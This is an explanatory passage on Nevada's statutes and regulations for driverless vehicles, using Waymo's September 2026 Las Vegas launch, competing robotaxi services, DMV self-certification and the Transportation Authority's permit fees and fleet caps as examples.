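# Nevada's autonomous-vehicle rules and Waymo's September 2026 Las Vegas launch

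## Waymo's Las Vegas service and the terms used in Nevada law

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its driverless ride service to the public in Las Vegas on 14 September 2026. Riders order a car through an app. The service was Waymo's first in Nevada, which has had a law on autonomous vehicles since 2011. Two chapters of the Nevada Revised Statutes, the state's collected laws, now govern such services. Chapter 482A covers the vehicle and what it must be able to do on the road. Chapter 706B, which the legislature added in 2017, covers the permit, fares, insurance, crash reports and penalties for businesses that sell rides. A company must satisfy both chapters before it can charge passengers, and it deals with a different state agency under each.

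### The service that opened in September

Waymo began by inviting riders, with a few dozen cars, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*, a Reuters story from launch day. More than 100,000 people had already registered their interest, according to Carscoops' *The City That Never Sleeps Now Has Taxi Drivers*. In Dallas and Houston, Waymo started taking riders from an interest list in February 2026 and didn't let everyone with the app hail a car until August. Herger (2026) wrote in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* that the cars were available to the general public. This was right in the sense that riders no longer had to work for Waymo, but a tourist who downloaded the app that evening would not necessarily have gotten a ride.

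Most of the cars are Ojais, electric vans that Zeekr builds in China and that run Waymo's sixth-generation driving system. The rest are Jaguar I-Paces.

Carscoops and Herger give the same boundaries for the launch area: from Boulder Junction up the Strip to Sahara Avenue, and from Spring Valley across to Winchester. Spring Valley, Winchester and the Strip are all in unincorporated Clark County, and the City of Las Vegas begins roughly at Sahara Avenue. On those boundaries, Waymo's service ran almost entirely outside the City of Las Vegas, although the city's mayor, Shelley Berkley, welcomed the cars to "our municipal streets". McCarthy, in *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport*, put the area at 24 square miles on 22 October and included downtown. Downtown is north of Sahara Avenue, so either the area had grown in five weeks or McCarthy described it loosely. Either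 way, it is small compared with the area of Waymo's Denver service, which opened earlier in September with 60 square miles, according to The Colorado Sun.

Airport trips require the county's consent. Waymo added Harry Reid International Airport in October, after the launch, with pickup zones on the ground level of Terminals 1 and 3. The launch accounts don't mention freeways. Starting on surface streets alone would fit Waymo's practice, since in Dallas it opened its service to everyone before it began driverless freeway tests. In November, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

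In July, when Waymo (2026) named Las Vegas among the next four cities to join its network, it described the existing network as operating around the clock. The launch reports mention no shorter hours for Las Vegas and give no prices there. For Denver, Waymo told The Colorado Sun that fares would be comparable to those of other ride-hailing services and would vary with the time of day and demand.

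Outlets disagree about whether Las Vegas was Waymo's 15th area or its 16th. Fifteen fits the company's own count. Quartz (2026) listed 11 places in July. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), and Las Vegas came next. *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur* (Loupia, 2026) also counts it as the 15th. Herger counts 16 "metropolitan areas" but doesn't list them. My guess is that this total treats San Jose and San Francisco as separate areas, as federal statisticians do.

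### How Waymo got there

The preparation took a little over ten months from the first announcement:

- 3 November 2025: Waymo (2025) announced that it would begin service the following summer, on the Strip from the start and "eventually" at the airport.
- 16 June 2026: the state published Waymo's application to run a paid service in Clark County with no more than 1,000 vehicles in its first year, in the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026).
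- 8 July 2026: Waymo wrote that it would "soon" drive in Las Vegas without a specialist behind the wheel, at first for employees only. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, reported that those rides began the same day.
- 20 August 2026: state commissioners unanimously approved the application, subject to conditions that Waymo had to meet before carrying paying passengers, as the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) announced a day later.
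- 14 September 2026: Waymo admitted its first public riders.

Waymo's cars were driving employees around Las Vegas with nobody at the wheel about six weeks before the commissioners voted in August. Nevada treats operating without a human driver and charging passengers as separate matters, and the vote concerned only charging passengers.

### Other driverless services in the city

Zoox, which Amazon owns, opened to the public in Las Vegas a year before Waymo, offering free rides from September 2025 (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Zoox launches its Las Vegas robotaxi service*, 2025). It started charging in August 2026 and by December was also taking bookings through Uber. Motional, which Hyundai controls, had carried Uber customers since March with a human behind the wheel and went fully driverless on 2 December (Broderick, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*,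 2026).

Tesla's status is less clear. It has state approval for up to 5,000 cars, and Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) lists it among the companies sharing the Strip in December. But The Las Vegas Focal's *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026) names only Waymo and Zoox as the services Motional was joining. Before the August vote, Tesla had interim permission for ten supervised cars, according to Fortune (2026). Both accounts could be right if Tesla still had supervisors aboard in December.

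### One trip in the terms of the law

Whether a supervisor sits in the car matters a good deal in Nevada, and the terms used in the statutes help explain why. These terms are easier to follow with an example, such as a passenger in Spring Valley who orders a Waymo to Allegiant Stadium for a Raiders football game. Waymo riders have their own pickup and drop-off area at the stadium under a partnership that Waymo (2026) announced in August.

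The automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive the car. In an Ojai, the hardware includes radar, 13 cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The system steers, brakes, detects pedestrians and times left turns across traffic. Engineers call this work the dynamic driving task. It does not include choosing the destination, so a passenger who types in "Allegiant Stadium" is not driving the car under this definition.

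Cars differ in how much of that task they perform. Nevada takes its categories from the six levels in SAE J3016, a standard published by the engineering society SAE International.

| SAE level | Who does what | Category in Nevada law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person drives; the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency | None |
| 1 | The car handles either steering or speed, and the person does the rest | None |
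| 2 | The car handles both, and the person watches the road throughout | None |
| 3 | The system does all the driving in certain conditions, and the person must be ready to take over | Autonomous vehicle |
| 4 | The system does all the driving in certain conditions and needs nobody to take over | Fully autonomous vehicle |
| 5 | The system does all the driving wherever a human driver could | Fully autonomous vehicle |

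Under Nevada Revised Statutes' *"Autonomous vehicle" defined*, an autonomous vehicle has an automated driving system "designed to function" at level 3, 4 or 5. Fully autonomous vehicles are the subset designed for level 4 or 5. Both definitions depend on the vehicle's design, so the Ojai would still be a level 4 vehicle if Waymo put a technician in the driver's seat for the trip to the stadium, and a level 2 car does not become an autonomous vehicle if its owner stops watching the road.

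For the passenger in Spring Valley, the important distinction is between levels 3 and 4. A level 3 car may need a human to take over the driving, and the only person aboard on this trip is in the back seat. *Testing or operation of autonomous vehicle* (2021), in the Nevada Revised Statutes, therefore requires any autonomous vehicle that is not fully autonomous to have a human operator seated where they can take control at once.

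The "certain conditions" of levels 3 and 4 are called the operational design domain, which describes where and when a system is designed to work properly. Nevada Revised Statutes' *"Operational design domain" defined* gives types of road, ranges of speed and environmental conditions as examples. The operational design domain differs from the service area, which is where Waymo offers rides. A quiet street in Henderson, south-east of the Strip, might suit the system but be outside the service area.

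The design domain can also affect what a passenger is entitled to. Nevada Revised Statutes' *Chapter 706B* (2026) forbids a company from taking a longer route than necessary unless the passenger requests it, and defines a longer route as any route other than the one with the lowest fare. If the cheapest way to the stadium used a freeway and the Ojai's design domain excluded freeways, the car would have to take surface streets, and the passenger might pay more. That would not break the rule, because the same section bars the state from counting as a violation anything the car does that is consistent with its design domain or technological capabilities.

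Suppose a fault halfway to the stadium leaves the system unable to drive. Under Nevada Revised Statutes' *Requirements for testing or operating vehicle upon highways in this State*, a fully autonomous vehicle must be capable of reaching a minimal risk condition, which means a reasonably safe state, such as a full stop. Pulling into a car park and stopping would clearly qualify. Stopping in a traffic lane outside the stadium an hour before kickoff is more doubtful, because whether that is "reasonably safe" depends on the traffic behind the car. The requirement applies only when the driving system itself fails. If police close the road to let the crowd across, the car must handle the closure under the ordinary traffic laws.

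An autonomous vehicle network company is an entity that, for compensation, connects a passenger to a fully autonomous vehicle, and it needs a network company permit to operate. The definition does not depend on who built or owns the car. The company provides "transportation services", which begin when it accepts the passenger's request and end when everyone has got out. The Ojai's empty drive to the pickup point in Spring Valley is therefore part of these services if Waymo has already accepted the booking, but its drive away from the stadium afterwards is not, unless Waymo has accepted another.

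### Who decides what

Two state agencies regulate the trip to the stadium. The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles (Nevada DMV) applies chapter 482A, which covers the conditions the vehicle and its technology must meet to drive on Nevada's roads. Under chapter 706B, the Nevada Transportation Authority ("the Authority") decides who may run a paid driverless service and regulates the companies that do.

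A trip to Terminal 1 would involve a third body, Clark County's Department of Aviation, which decides whether a company may serve Harry Reid International Airport. The county has far less say over the streets. It does not issue the Authority's permits, and it complained to Fortune in August that it was "directly impacted" by robotaxis it had no part in authorising.

The federal government regulates the car as a product. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the safety standards that new vehicles must meet nationwide, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall.

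## Permission to drive without a person in the car

In Nevada, a car may drive with nobody inside once a manufacturer or developer has certified to the Nevada DMV that it meets chapter 482A and the owner has registered it. The state issues no separate driverless permit. The chapter's main requirement is that the car can reach a minimal risk condition. The legislature created these rules in three acts, in 2011, 2013 and 2017. The DMV checked much more in the early years than it does now.

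### The 2011 act and Google's testing licence

In *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars*, Calo (2011) argued that driverless cars were probably already legal in Nevada because no law forbade them, but expected Assembly Bill 511, then before the legislature, to remove any doubt. Google lobbied for the bill, according to Popular Science's *Nevada Is the First State to Pass Driverless Car Legislation* (2011). It passed the Assembly 36 to 6 and the Senate 20 to 1, and LegiScan's *NV AB511* (2011) dates its final step to 17 June 2011.

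The final act left the detailed driving rules to the DMV, as Calo (2011) reported in *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*. Popular Science named the Department of Transportation, which was correct for an early version of the bill. *NRS 482A.100* (Nevada Revised Statutes, 2013) required the DMV's rules to set minimum safety standards and insurance requirements and to confine testing to specified areas.

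Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012) took effect on 1 March 2012. A company that wanted a testing licence had to:

- prove that its cars had already driven at least 10,000 miles in autonomous mode, in varied weather, on different types of road, by day and night;
- demonstrate the technology to the DMV for approval;
- propose the places where it would test, and satisfy the DMV that its cars could cope with conditions there;
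- keep two trained people in every test car, one of them in the driving position, unless the DMV agreed otherwise in advance;
- fit a recorder that saved the sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision.

In May 2012, Google obtained Nevada's first licence for testing self-driving cars, according to *Nevada DMV grants first self-driving car testing license to Google*. Google's self-driving project later became Waymo.

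The 2012 rules also let an operator send out a car with nobody aboard, once the car was past testing and its manufacturer or a licensed inspection facility had certified that it could run without the operator physically present. The certificate had to confirm that if the technology failed with no operator to take over, the car would move safely out of traffic and stop. Today's minimal risk condition is looser because a car can meet it by stopping wherever that is reasonably safe.

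### Carmakers and the 2013 amendments

Nevada allowed cars to drive without a person inside well before the technology was ready. In March 2013, Alfredo Alonso, a lobbyist for the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, told state senators that autonomous vehicles might be on the roads in five to ten years. He and a colleague, Curt Augustine, were there to support Senate Bill 313, which the Alliance wanted so that Nevada's law would match newer ones in California and Florida.

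The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2013) record that carmakers wanted a person in every test car for safety on real streets. They also wanted protection from lawsuits when somebody else converted one of their cars and the conversion caused a crash, and a larger testing bond, partly to keep hobbyists from building autonomous cars in their garages. Google's representative, David Goldwater, took no clear side and said the company had not finished its legal analysis. Augustine asked who would get the ticket if a car crashed with no person inside, a problem the bill did not solve.

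The Assembly passed the bill 39 to 1, the Senate passed it 20 to 0, and the governor approved it on 2 June 2013, according to LegiScan's *NV SB313* (2013). The bill moved some of the conditions for testing from the DMV's rules into statute. Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.070* (2014) required a test car to have a human operator who sat where they could take immediate control, monitored the car's operation, and was capable of taking over. The DMV could waive its own two-person rule but not this statutory requirement.

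The 2012 rules allowed a certified car to operate empty, but a company could not test an empty car, so it is hard to see how a manufacturer could have gathered the evidence for such a certificate on Nevada's roads.

### What Assembly Bill 69 changed in 2017

Assembly Bill 69 came from the Governor's Office of Economic Development. The bill was meant to draw the industry to Nevada while keeping a sufficient level of safety, according to Stinnesbeck's *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), published by the legislature's research staff. The Senate passed it 21 to 0, and the governor signed it on 16 June 2017 (Plural Policy, *AB 69*, 2017).

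Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) prints the old and new wording together, which makes the changes easy to follow.

| Subject | Before the 2017 act | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the car | Required in tests | Required in tests and ordinary use, except in a fully autonomous vehicle that can reach a minimal risk condition |
| That person's job | Monitor the car and be able to take over | Be able to take over |
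| Federal safety standards | The car must meet them all to be registered | The car must carry the federal certification label to be registered |
| State traffic law | Every autonomous vehicle must be capable of obeying it | Every autonomous vehicle "with a human operator" must be |
| DMV rules | Must set safety standards and limit test areas | May require certification, but may not add requirements to the chapter's own |
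| Driver's licence | The DMV must create a special endorsement | No endorsement |

The act is best known for allowing empty cars on the road, but it made the rules for level 3 cars stricter by requiring a human operator in the seat during everyday driving, not only during testing. It also dropped the duty to monitor, which made sense because a level 3 system drives without someone watching the road.

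The act also resolved Augustine's question about the ticket. When an automated driving system is engaged, the "driver" in traffic law is whoever caused it to engage. In a fully autonomous vehicle, however, a human being who engages the system counts as the driver only if they own the car. A passenger who taps a button to start a Waymo ride is therefore not the driver. Waymo can be the driver, because the exclusion covers only human beings and Waymo is a company. Someone who engages the system in their own level 4 car would be the driver even while asleep in the back.

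A 2025 bill, Senate Bill 395, would have required a human operator in fully autonomous vehicles, at least until the technology had proved safe and reliable, according to the National Law Review. The Senate passed it on 16 April 2025. Plural Policy's *SB 395* (2025) shows that it died in the Assembly on 24 May, when the legislature's rules allowed no further action.

### The test for an empty car

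The current conditions are in Chapter 482A of the Nevada Revised Statutes and apply in a fixed order. They would apply, for example, to an Ojai driving empty to a pickup in Spring Valley.

1. The Ojai is a level 4 vehicle, so the chapter applies. For a level 2 car the inquiry would end here.
2. NRS 482A.070 starts from the rule that an autonomous vehicle on a public road needs a human operator, seated where they can take immediate manual control and capable of doing so.
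3. The same section excuses a fully autonomous vehicle, provided that its automated driving system is engaged and it satisfies paragraph (b) of NRS 482A.080(2).
4. Paragraph (b) requires the car to be capable of achieving a minimal risk condition. If the Ojai is, it may travel empty.

The chapter requires a car to be capable of stopping safely after a failure, but it sets no minimum success rate and no method for measuring one. A car that stopped safely after 99 of 100 failures would be "capable" in the ordinary sense of the word, and perhaps so would one that did so after 80.

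Under NRS 482A.200, no state motor vehicle or traffic law requires a human driver in a fully autonomous vehicle that is driving itself. The section also treats the vehicle's driving system as performing any physical act that the law would require of a driver. If a statute requires a driver to signal before turning, the Ojai's system satisfies it by switching on the indicator. The exception is for acts that "by their nature" cannot apply to such a system, which presumably include handing a driving licence to a police officer.

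Nevada DMV's paperwork and the state statute appear to disagree on whether a level 4 car that cannot reach a minimal risk condition may be tested. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Registry Application* (2024) has companies acknowledge that such a car needs a human operator ready to take control, which suggests that it may be tested with one. But NRS 482A.080(2) requires fully autonomous vehicles to be able to reach a minimal risk condition even with a human operator, so on the statute's wording the car could not be tested either way. The form's approach is more practical, because early prototypes are the cars most likely to need a person as backup.

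### Whether an empty car must be capable of obeying traffic law

A larger problem is that NRS chapter 482A, read literally, requires an Ojai to be capable of obeying traffic law when a technician is at the wheel but not when the car is empty. Before 2017, *NRS 482A.080* (2013) barred every autonomous vehicle from the road unless it was capable of complying with traffic law. Assembly Bill 69 moved that condition to the opening of subsection 2 and limited the subsection to vehicles "with a human operator". The exception for empty cars refers only to paragraph (b), on the minimal risk condition, and not to the opening words about traffic law.

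This looks like a drafting mistake. The definition of a minimal risk condition concerns a vehicle "operating without a human driver", so paragraph (b) would be out of place in a subsection meant only for cars with an operator aboard. There is also no obvious reason to require less of a car with nobody in it to correct its errors.

Still, a lawyer arguing for the literal reading could fairly point out that the drafters revised the sentence containing "with a human operator" and kept the phrase. The first reprint of Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017), dated 2 June, included it in a sentence about vehicles "tested or used" on a highway. The second reprint, a day later, changed "used" to "operated".

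Under Nevada Revised Statutes (NRS) 706B.070, nothing in chapter 706B exempts anyone from the laws on operating a motor vehicle, apart from certain chapters on utilities and commercial carriers. Waymo must therefore still obey traffic laws, such as stopping at red lights, when it holds a network company permit. But the section only preserves existing duties and does not require a car to be capable of complying before it drives. Chapter 706B also forbids a company to connect a passenger to a car that does not comply with chapter 482A, so the company still has to meet whatever chapter 482A requires of an empty car.

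The difference would matter for a car with a known fault, such as an Ojai whose software regularly failed to stop for school buses. With a technician aboard, the car would be unlawful as soon as it reached a public road, whether or not it met a bus. On the literal reading, the same car would break the law when empty only if it failed to stop for a bus.

The DMV does not follow the literal reading, at least for tests. Its application form requires a company to certify that every test car, with or without an operator, can comply with all applicable traffic laws. That is the better reading of what the legislature meant, but the DMV is not allowed to add to the chapter's requirements, so a company could challenge the certification requirement. A working group of the state's traffic safety committee first met in January 2026 to clarify responsibilities under the autonomous-vehicle programme, according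 to Nevada DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The group would do well to start with this subsection.

### Testing and operation

The DMV handles testing and operation separately, but a fully autonomous vehicle can drive with no one aboard in either case.

The DMV's current rules, in *Chapter 482A* of the Nevada Administrative Code, require a certificate of compliance, a testing certificate and special licence plates for testing. The company lists each car by its identification number, and its representative initials a series of statements about the cars and signs them under penalty of perjury. The company must also provide $5 million in insurance or other security and report certain crashes to the DMV. The application form lists fees of $100 for the testing certificate, $20.50 for each car added and $12 for each one renewed. Processing takes seven to ten business days after the DMV accepts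 the application.

The DMV then sends out red plates. A car used only for testing does not need ordinary registration, but it must carry the testing certificate where a police officer can examine it, even when nobody is inside.

The main step in getting permission to operate is self-certification. The manufacturer or developer states that the vehicle meets the law, and the DMV accepts this statement in place of a government test. A licensed certification facility may make the statement instead. The owner then registers the car much like any other. The DMV charges no fee for this certification and does not require the testing bond or the crash reports.

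An operating certificate covers a make, model and year, unlike a testing application, which covers individual cars. Waymo would need one certificate for the Ojai and another for the Jaguar I-Pace, or at least a packet that listed both. The DMV says it bases certification "only" on make, model and year, so new driving software would not seem to require a new certificate, even though it might change how the car drives far more than a new model year would.

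### What the DMV does not check

The Nevada DMV reviews the packet but says it does not test or certify vehicles. It no longer examines most of what it did in 2012. Companies no longer have to prove 10,000 miles of driving, demonstrate their technology or get approval for particular streets. The certificate covers only NRS 482A.070 and 482A.080, neither of which mentions a crash recorder.

The term "certificate of compliance" can mislead because the DMV uses it in two ways. In the DMV's rules, it is a document that the manufacturer, the developer or a certification facility submits, but the DMV's presentations describe it as something the DMV issues after reviewing the packet, which sounds like an official finding. When Tesla completed its operating certification, this confirmed only that Tesla had made the required statement and the DMV had accepted the paperwork. EVMagz took it as an official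 finding and reported that it confirmed Tesla's system met state safety requirements.

Independent certification facilities can provide an outside check, but their use is optional. The rules for these facilities have also loosened. In 2012 an applicant for a facility licence had to submit proof of its expertise in judging the safety of autonomous vehicles, but now it certifies this itself. It must still post $500,000 in security, and the DMV may inspect the facility.

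Self-certification gives the DMV something to enforce, because a company that knowingly lies on its forms commits an offence. But a false statement is hard to prove when the standard is as loose as being "capable" of reaching a "reasonably safe state".

### What Waymo filed

The dates of Waymo's DMV filings are not public. The DMV's rules make documents about testing or operating autonomous vehicles confidential unless the company consents to their release or a court orders it. The June 2026 application that the state published was submitted to the Authority for a network company permit.

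Secret Las Vegas's preview of the service listed operating self-certification among the steps Waymo still had to complete before it could run driverless cars commercially. A network company may not send a passenger a car that doesn't comply with chapter 482A, so if Waymo followed the rules, it must have had that certificate and registered its cars by 14 September.

It is less clear whether Waymo ran the employee rides that began in July as driverless tests, with red plates, or as operation, with ordinary registration. Footage from 5 September in *Waymo, Vay, and Zoox in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) shows a Waymo with a safety driver and the special plate for autonomous cars, so the company was still testing in the city nine days before the launch. It could still have had an operating certificate by then, with some cars in testing and others ready for passengers.

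### A level 3 car, a supervised Tesla and a Zoox

Waymo's cars fit the chapter fairly comfortably. Other vehicles are more awkward.

Suppose someone in Henderson buys a level 3 car that can drive itself in slow freeway traffic. Before registering it, the owner must sign an affidavit that the operator has been trained in what the system can and cannot do. On the freeway, the operator must stay in the driving position and be able to take "immediate" control. Since 2017, chapter 482A has not required the operator to monitor the car, so reading a book seems to be allowed, at least under this chapter. Sleeping is not allowed, because a sleeping person cannot take control immediately. A reader who needed several seconds to look up and understand the traffic might also fail to meet that requirement.

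A Tesla that its owner must supervise throughout is a level 2 car, so chapter 482A does not cover it and the owner is its driver. Tesla's robotaxis are treated differently, even when they carry a supervisor. According to EVMagz, Tesla obtained DMV certification for testing in September 2025 and later for operation, which makes sense only if it presented the cars as level 3 or above.

If the car is level 3, the supervisor must sit at the wheel. If it is level 4, the supervisor could sit in the front passenger seat, but probably couldn't take full manual control at once from there, so the car would be lawful only if it also qualified to drive empty. Certification is by make, model and year, so if Tesla's robotaxis match cars it sells to the public, the same description would fit a level 4 taxi and a level 2 family car. The DMV would depend on the owner's registration papers to tell them apart.

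Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel, so nobody inside could serve as the human operator that NRS 482A.070 requires. It can use Nevada's roads only under the exception for fully autonomous vehicles. That exception requires the vehicle to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, and putting an employee aboard would not be a legal substitute for that ability.

The federal label is a greater difficulty for a car without controls for a human driver. NRS 482A.080(1) bars an autonomous vehicle from registration unless it carries the label described in a federal regulation, 49 C.F.R. § 567.4. On this label, usually fixed near the driver's door, the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle conforms to the federal safety standards in force when it was built. This is also self-certification, since NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. Some of those standards assume that a car has controls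 for a human driver, so the manufacturer of a car without them must either conclude that it can truthfully certify the vehicle or ask NHTSA for an exemption.

For testing, the Nevada DMV's form requires either the label or proof of an NHTSA exemption that allows testing without it. The rule for operation is less clear. The car must be registered, and the statute requires the label, with no exception for cars that have a federal exemption. The next subsection lets the DMV grant exemptions, but from state motor vehicle and traffic laws. The DMV's 2026 presentation adds that operating vehicles must comply with *all* federal safety standards, which is closer to the wording the legislature removed in 2017.

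An exempted car might still qualify if it carried an amended label listing the standards it did not meet. Loupia reported that Zoox has charged passengers in Las Vegas since August, so the state has evidently found some way to accept the company's vehicles. The filings that would show how are confidential, as are Waymo's.

A person may also control an empty car remotely. Herger's September footage includes an empty car from Vay, whose cars work this way. If the remote operator does the steering and braking, the car has a human driver rather than an automated driving system, and the exception for fully autonomous vehicles does not apply.

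## Permission to charge passengers

Certification and registration allow Waymo to send an empty Ojai around Las Vegas. To sell rides in it, Waymo also needs a network company permit from the Authority. The Authority must issue one to any applicant that meets the requirements of chapter 706B, which don't include showing that the city needs more cars for hire. Taxi and limousine operators therefore had a weak case in August 2026 when they opposed the applications of Waymo, Tesla and an Uber subsidiary by arguing that there would be too many vehicles.

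### Free rides and the words "for compensation"

Under NRS 706B.030, a business is a network company only if it connects passengers to cars "for compensation", so a business that receives none can carry passengers without a permit. Chapter 706B does not define "compensation".

Zoox's first public rides in Las Vegas, in September 2025, were free because the company did not yet have regulatory approval to charge fares (Mathews, 2025, *Amazon-owned Zoox launches free, limited public service in Las Vegas*). On the simplest reading of the rules, a free ride involves no compensation and therefore needs no permit.

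But the chapter uses "fare", rather than "compensation", for what a passenger pays, and it allows for companies that charge no fare. A receipt, for example, must itemise "the fare, if any". A company may also contract with the Nevada Health Authority to help with transport for its programmes. The state would then presumably pay, and the passenger might not. Compensation therefore seems to include money from someone other than the passenger.

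Zoox's riders could travel only between approved stops, including Resorts World, the Luxor and Topgolf. If one of those venues had paid Zoox to stop there, Zoox would probably have needed a permit even though its passengers paid nothing. Mathews mentions no such payments. Publicity and rider feedback probably don't count as compensation, because if they did, almost every free trial would count and the words "for compensation" would exclude very little.

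Mathews does not name the regulator whose approval Zoox was waiting for. Zoox may have needed more than the Authority's approval, since it had also agreed to apply for a federal exemption for its vehicle. PBS later reported that the federal government had approved some robotaxis without steering wheels.

Waymo's employee rides in July 2026 are an easier case. Assuming the employees rode free, Waymo wasn't charging passengers. It benefited from their feedback, but the only money involved was the wages it paid them. The answer would be different if Waymo had deducted fares from those wages or sold rides to employees' friends.

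### Ride-hailing companies and taxi companies

Nevada has two other ways to authorize paid rides in autonomous vehicles, one for taxi companies and one for ride-hailing companies, which the law calls transportation network companies.

| | Network company | Ride-hailing company | Taxi company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Chapter 706B | Chapter 706A | NRS 706.88398 |
| Cars | Level 4 or 5 | Level 3, 4 or 5 | Level 4 or 5 |
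| Employee aboard | Not required | Required at all times | Not required |
| Permission | Network company permit | Ride-hailing permit | Taxi certificate, network company permit and a further permit to combine the two |

Since 2021, under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706A*, a ride-hailing company may connect passengers to a "monitored autonomous vehicle", in which an employee of the vehicle's owner is physically present whenever it operates. The owner pays the ride-hailing company for each connection or under some other fee arrangement. The chapter has no rule on where the employee must sit, although under chapter 482A the operator of a level 3 car must be in the driving position.

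This fits the rides that Uber and Motional offered in Las Vegas before Motional's cars went fully driverless in December. Uber needed approval under chapter 706B for the driverless rides, even though it doesn't build the cars, because the definition of a network company covers whoever connects passengers to them. Its subsidiary Aviari had received that approval in August.

It is less clear whether Uber needed a network company permit from the start. A level 4 car counts as fully autonomous even with a monitor aboard, so chapter 706B, read literally, would have covered Uber's rides in March if Motional's cars were already designed for level 4. But under NRS 706A.075, the rules for monitored vehicles do not apply when a company holds a network company permit, which suggests that the legislature meant the two permits as alternatives. Requiring both would also leave the 2021 route useful mainly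 for level 3 cars. The literal reading is therefore probably wrong, though chapter 706B does not explicitly rule it out.

Waymo could not easily have used the ride-hailing route for its own app. That route requires the vehicle's owner to make an agreement with a ride-hailing company, and Waymo would have been both. It would have needed a partner or a second company.

The taxi companies that objected to the robotaxis can also get permission to use driverless cars. Clark County taxis have a separate regulator, the Taxicab Authority. According to Public.Law's *Use of fully autonomous vehicles*, a copy of the statute last updated in 2021, that regulator "shall authorize" a taxi company to use driverless cars if the cars comply with chapter 482A and the taxi rules and the company holds the two permits in the table. The company must follow both sets of rules where both apply to the combined operation.

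### Waymo's application, docket 26-06007

The Authority's detailed rules are in chapter 706B of the Nevada Administrative Code (NAC). NAC 706B.300 required Waymo's application to include:

- a general description of the service, including its fares and rules;
- the qualifications and experience of the people who would run it;
- a general description of the technology;
- the company's formation documents and, if it was formed in another state, proof that it could do business in Nevada;
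- its state business licence, if applicable;
- an insurance policy that met the $1.5 million minimum and named the Authority as an additional insured.

The description of the technology does not have to show how well the cars drive. NAC 706B.300 sets no mileage requirement or maximum crash rate, and the Authority may not adopt regulations on matters that chapter 482A covers. Waymo asked the Authority to keep parts of its application confidential. The public could read a redacted copy at the Authority's office in Las Vegas.

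The Nevada Transportation Authority dated its notice of Waymo's application 16 June 2026 and accepted protests until 16 July. The Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) for 20 August listed all three robotaxi applications as items 63 to 65 and allowed the commissioners to vote on them as a block. Staff had finished investigating all three by then.

The vote on Waymo came 65 days after the notice. Going by the dates in the Nevada Transportation Authority's *2026 Public Notices* (2026), Tesla waited 76 days and Aviari 38. These waits didn't necessarily break the 30-day limit in NRS 706B.130, which applies only once the application is complete and the applicant has been found to meet the requirements, so time spent investigating doesn't count.

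The vote approved the application but did not issue the permit. A day later, the Authority announced that it would issue permits once staff had verified that each company met the conditions in its order, but it gave no date. If Waymo charged its first public riders on 14 September, the Authority must have issued the permit by then, within 25 days of the vote. If the vote counted as the finding that Waymo met the requirements, the 30-day limit would have expired on 19 September.

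The permit gives Waymo no property right, and transferring it requires a new application and a $200 fee. The same requirement applies to the sale of 15 percent or more of a corporation's stock, with exceptions such as an initial public offering. Waymo is a limited-liability company, however, and for those companies NAC 706B.300 refers to the sale of "the membership" without giving a percentage. It is therefore unclear whether the sale of a small stake in Waymo would require an application.

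### The application fee and the fleet cap

An applicant's fee depends on how many cars it wants to use in its first 12 months. The fee is $60,000 for Waymo's cap of 1,000 cars and $300,000 for the 5,000 cars in Tesla's application, or $60 a car in both cases.

The fee rises in steps, with bands that end at 100, 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 7,000 cars. At the top of each band, it works out to $60 a car. A company that wants 1,001 cars pays $150,000, the same as one that wants 2,500, so companies have little reason to request fewer cars than their band allows. Above 7,000 cars, the fee is a flat $500,000, which is less than $60 a car for fleets larger than 8,333.

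These steps may help explain Tesla's large request, because a company that expects slightly more than 2,500 cars has to pay for 5,000. *Nevada Approved 8,000 Robotaxis in One Meeting. Clark County Has 3,530 Taxis* (Nakamura, 2026) reports that Tesla's chief Cybercab engineer, Eric Early, told the commissioners that Tesla would be happy to reach 2,500 cars within a year, "maybe a bit higher than that".

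The fee is not refundable. If Waymo used only 50 cars in its first year, it would have paid $1,200 for each of them.

NAC 706B.300 also bases the cap on the number of vehicles a company will use "cumulatively" within the first 12 months. If Waymo started with 50 Jaguars and later replaced them with 50 Ojais, it would have used 100 vehicles without ever having more than 50 in service. The Authority's announcement, however, describes Tesla's 5,000 as a "fleet", which sounds more like the number in service at one time. Waymo is far enough below 1,000 that the difference shouldn't matter soon, but it could matter to Zoox, whose permit covers 100 vehicles according to Nakamura.

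The permit must record any limit that follows from the fee. The fee schedule covers only the first 12 months and leaves unclear whether the limit then ends or continues until the Authority changes it.

It is also unclear how the cap applies to partnerships. Chapter 706B allows network companies to collaborate, and Uber's customers can book Zoox vehicles. A Zoox that picks up an Uber customer could count towards Zoox's 100 vehicles, Aviari's 1,000, or both. The fee rule refers to vehicles that the applicant will "utilize", and either company could be said to utilize that Zoox.

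### Why some reports give 8,000 vehicles

On 20 August, the commissioners approved up to 7,000 vehicles: 5,000 for Tesla, 1,000 for Waymo and 1,000 for Aviari. The agenda and the Authority's announcement give the same figure for each company.

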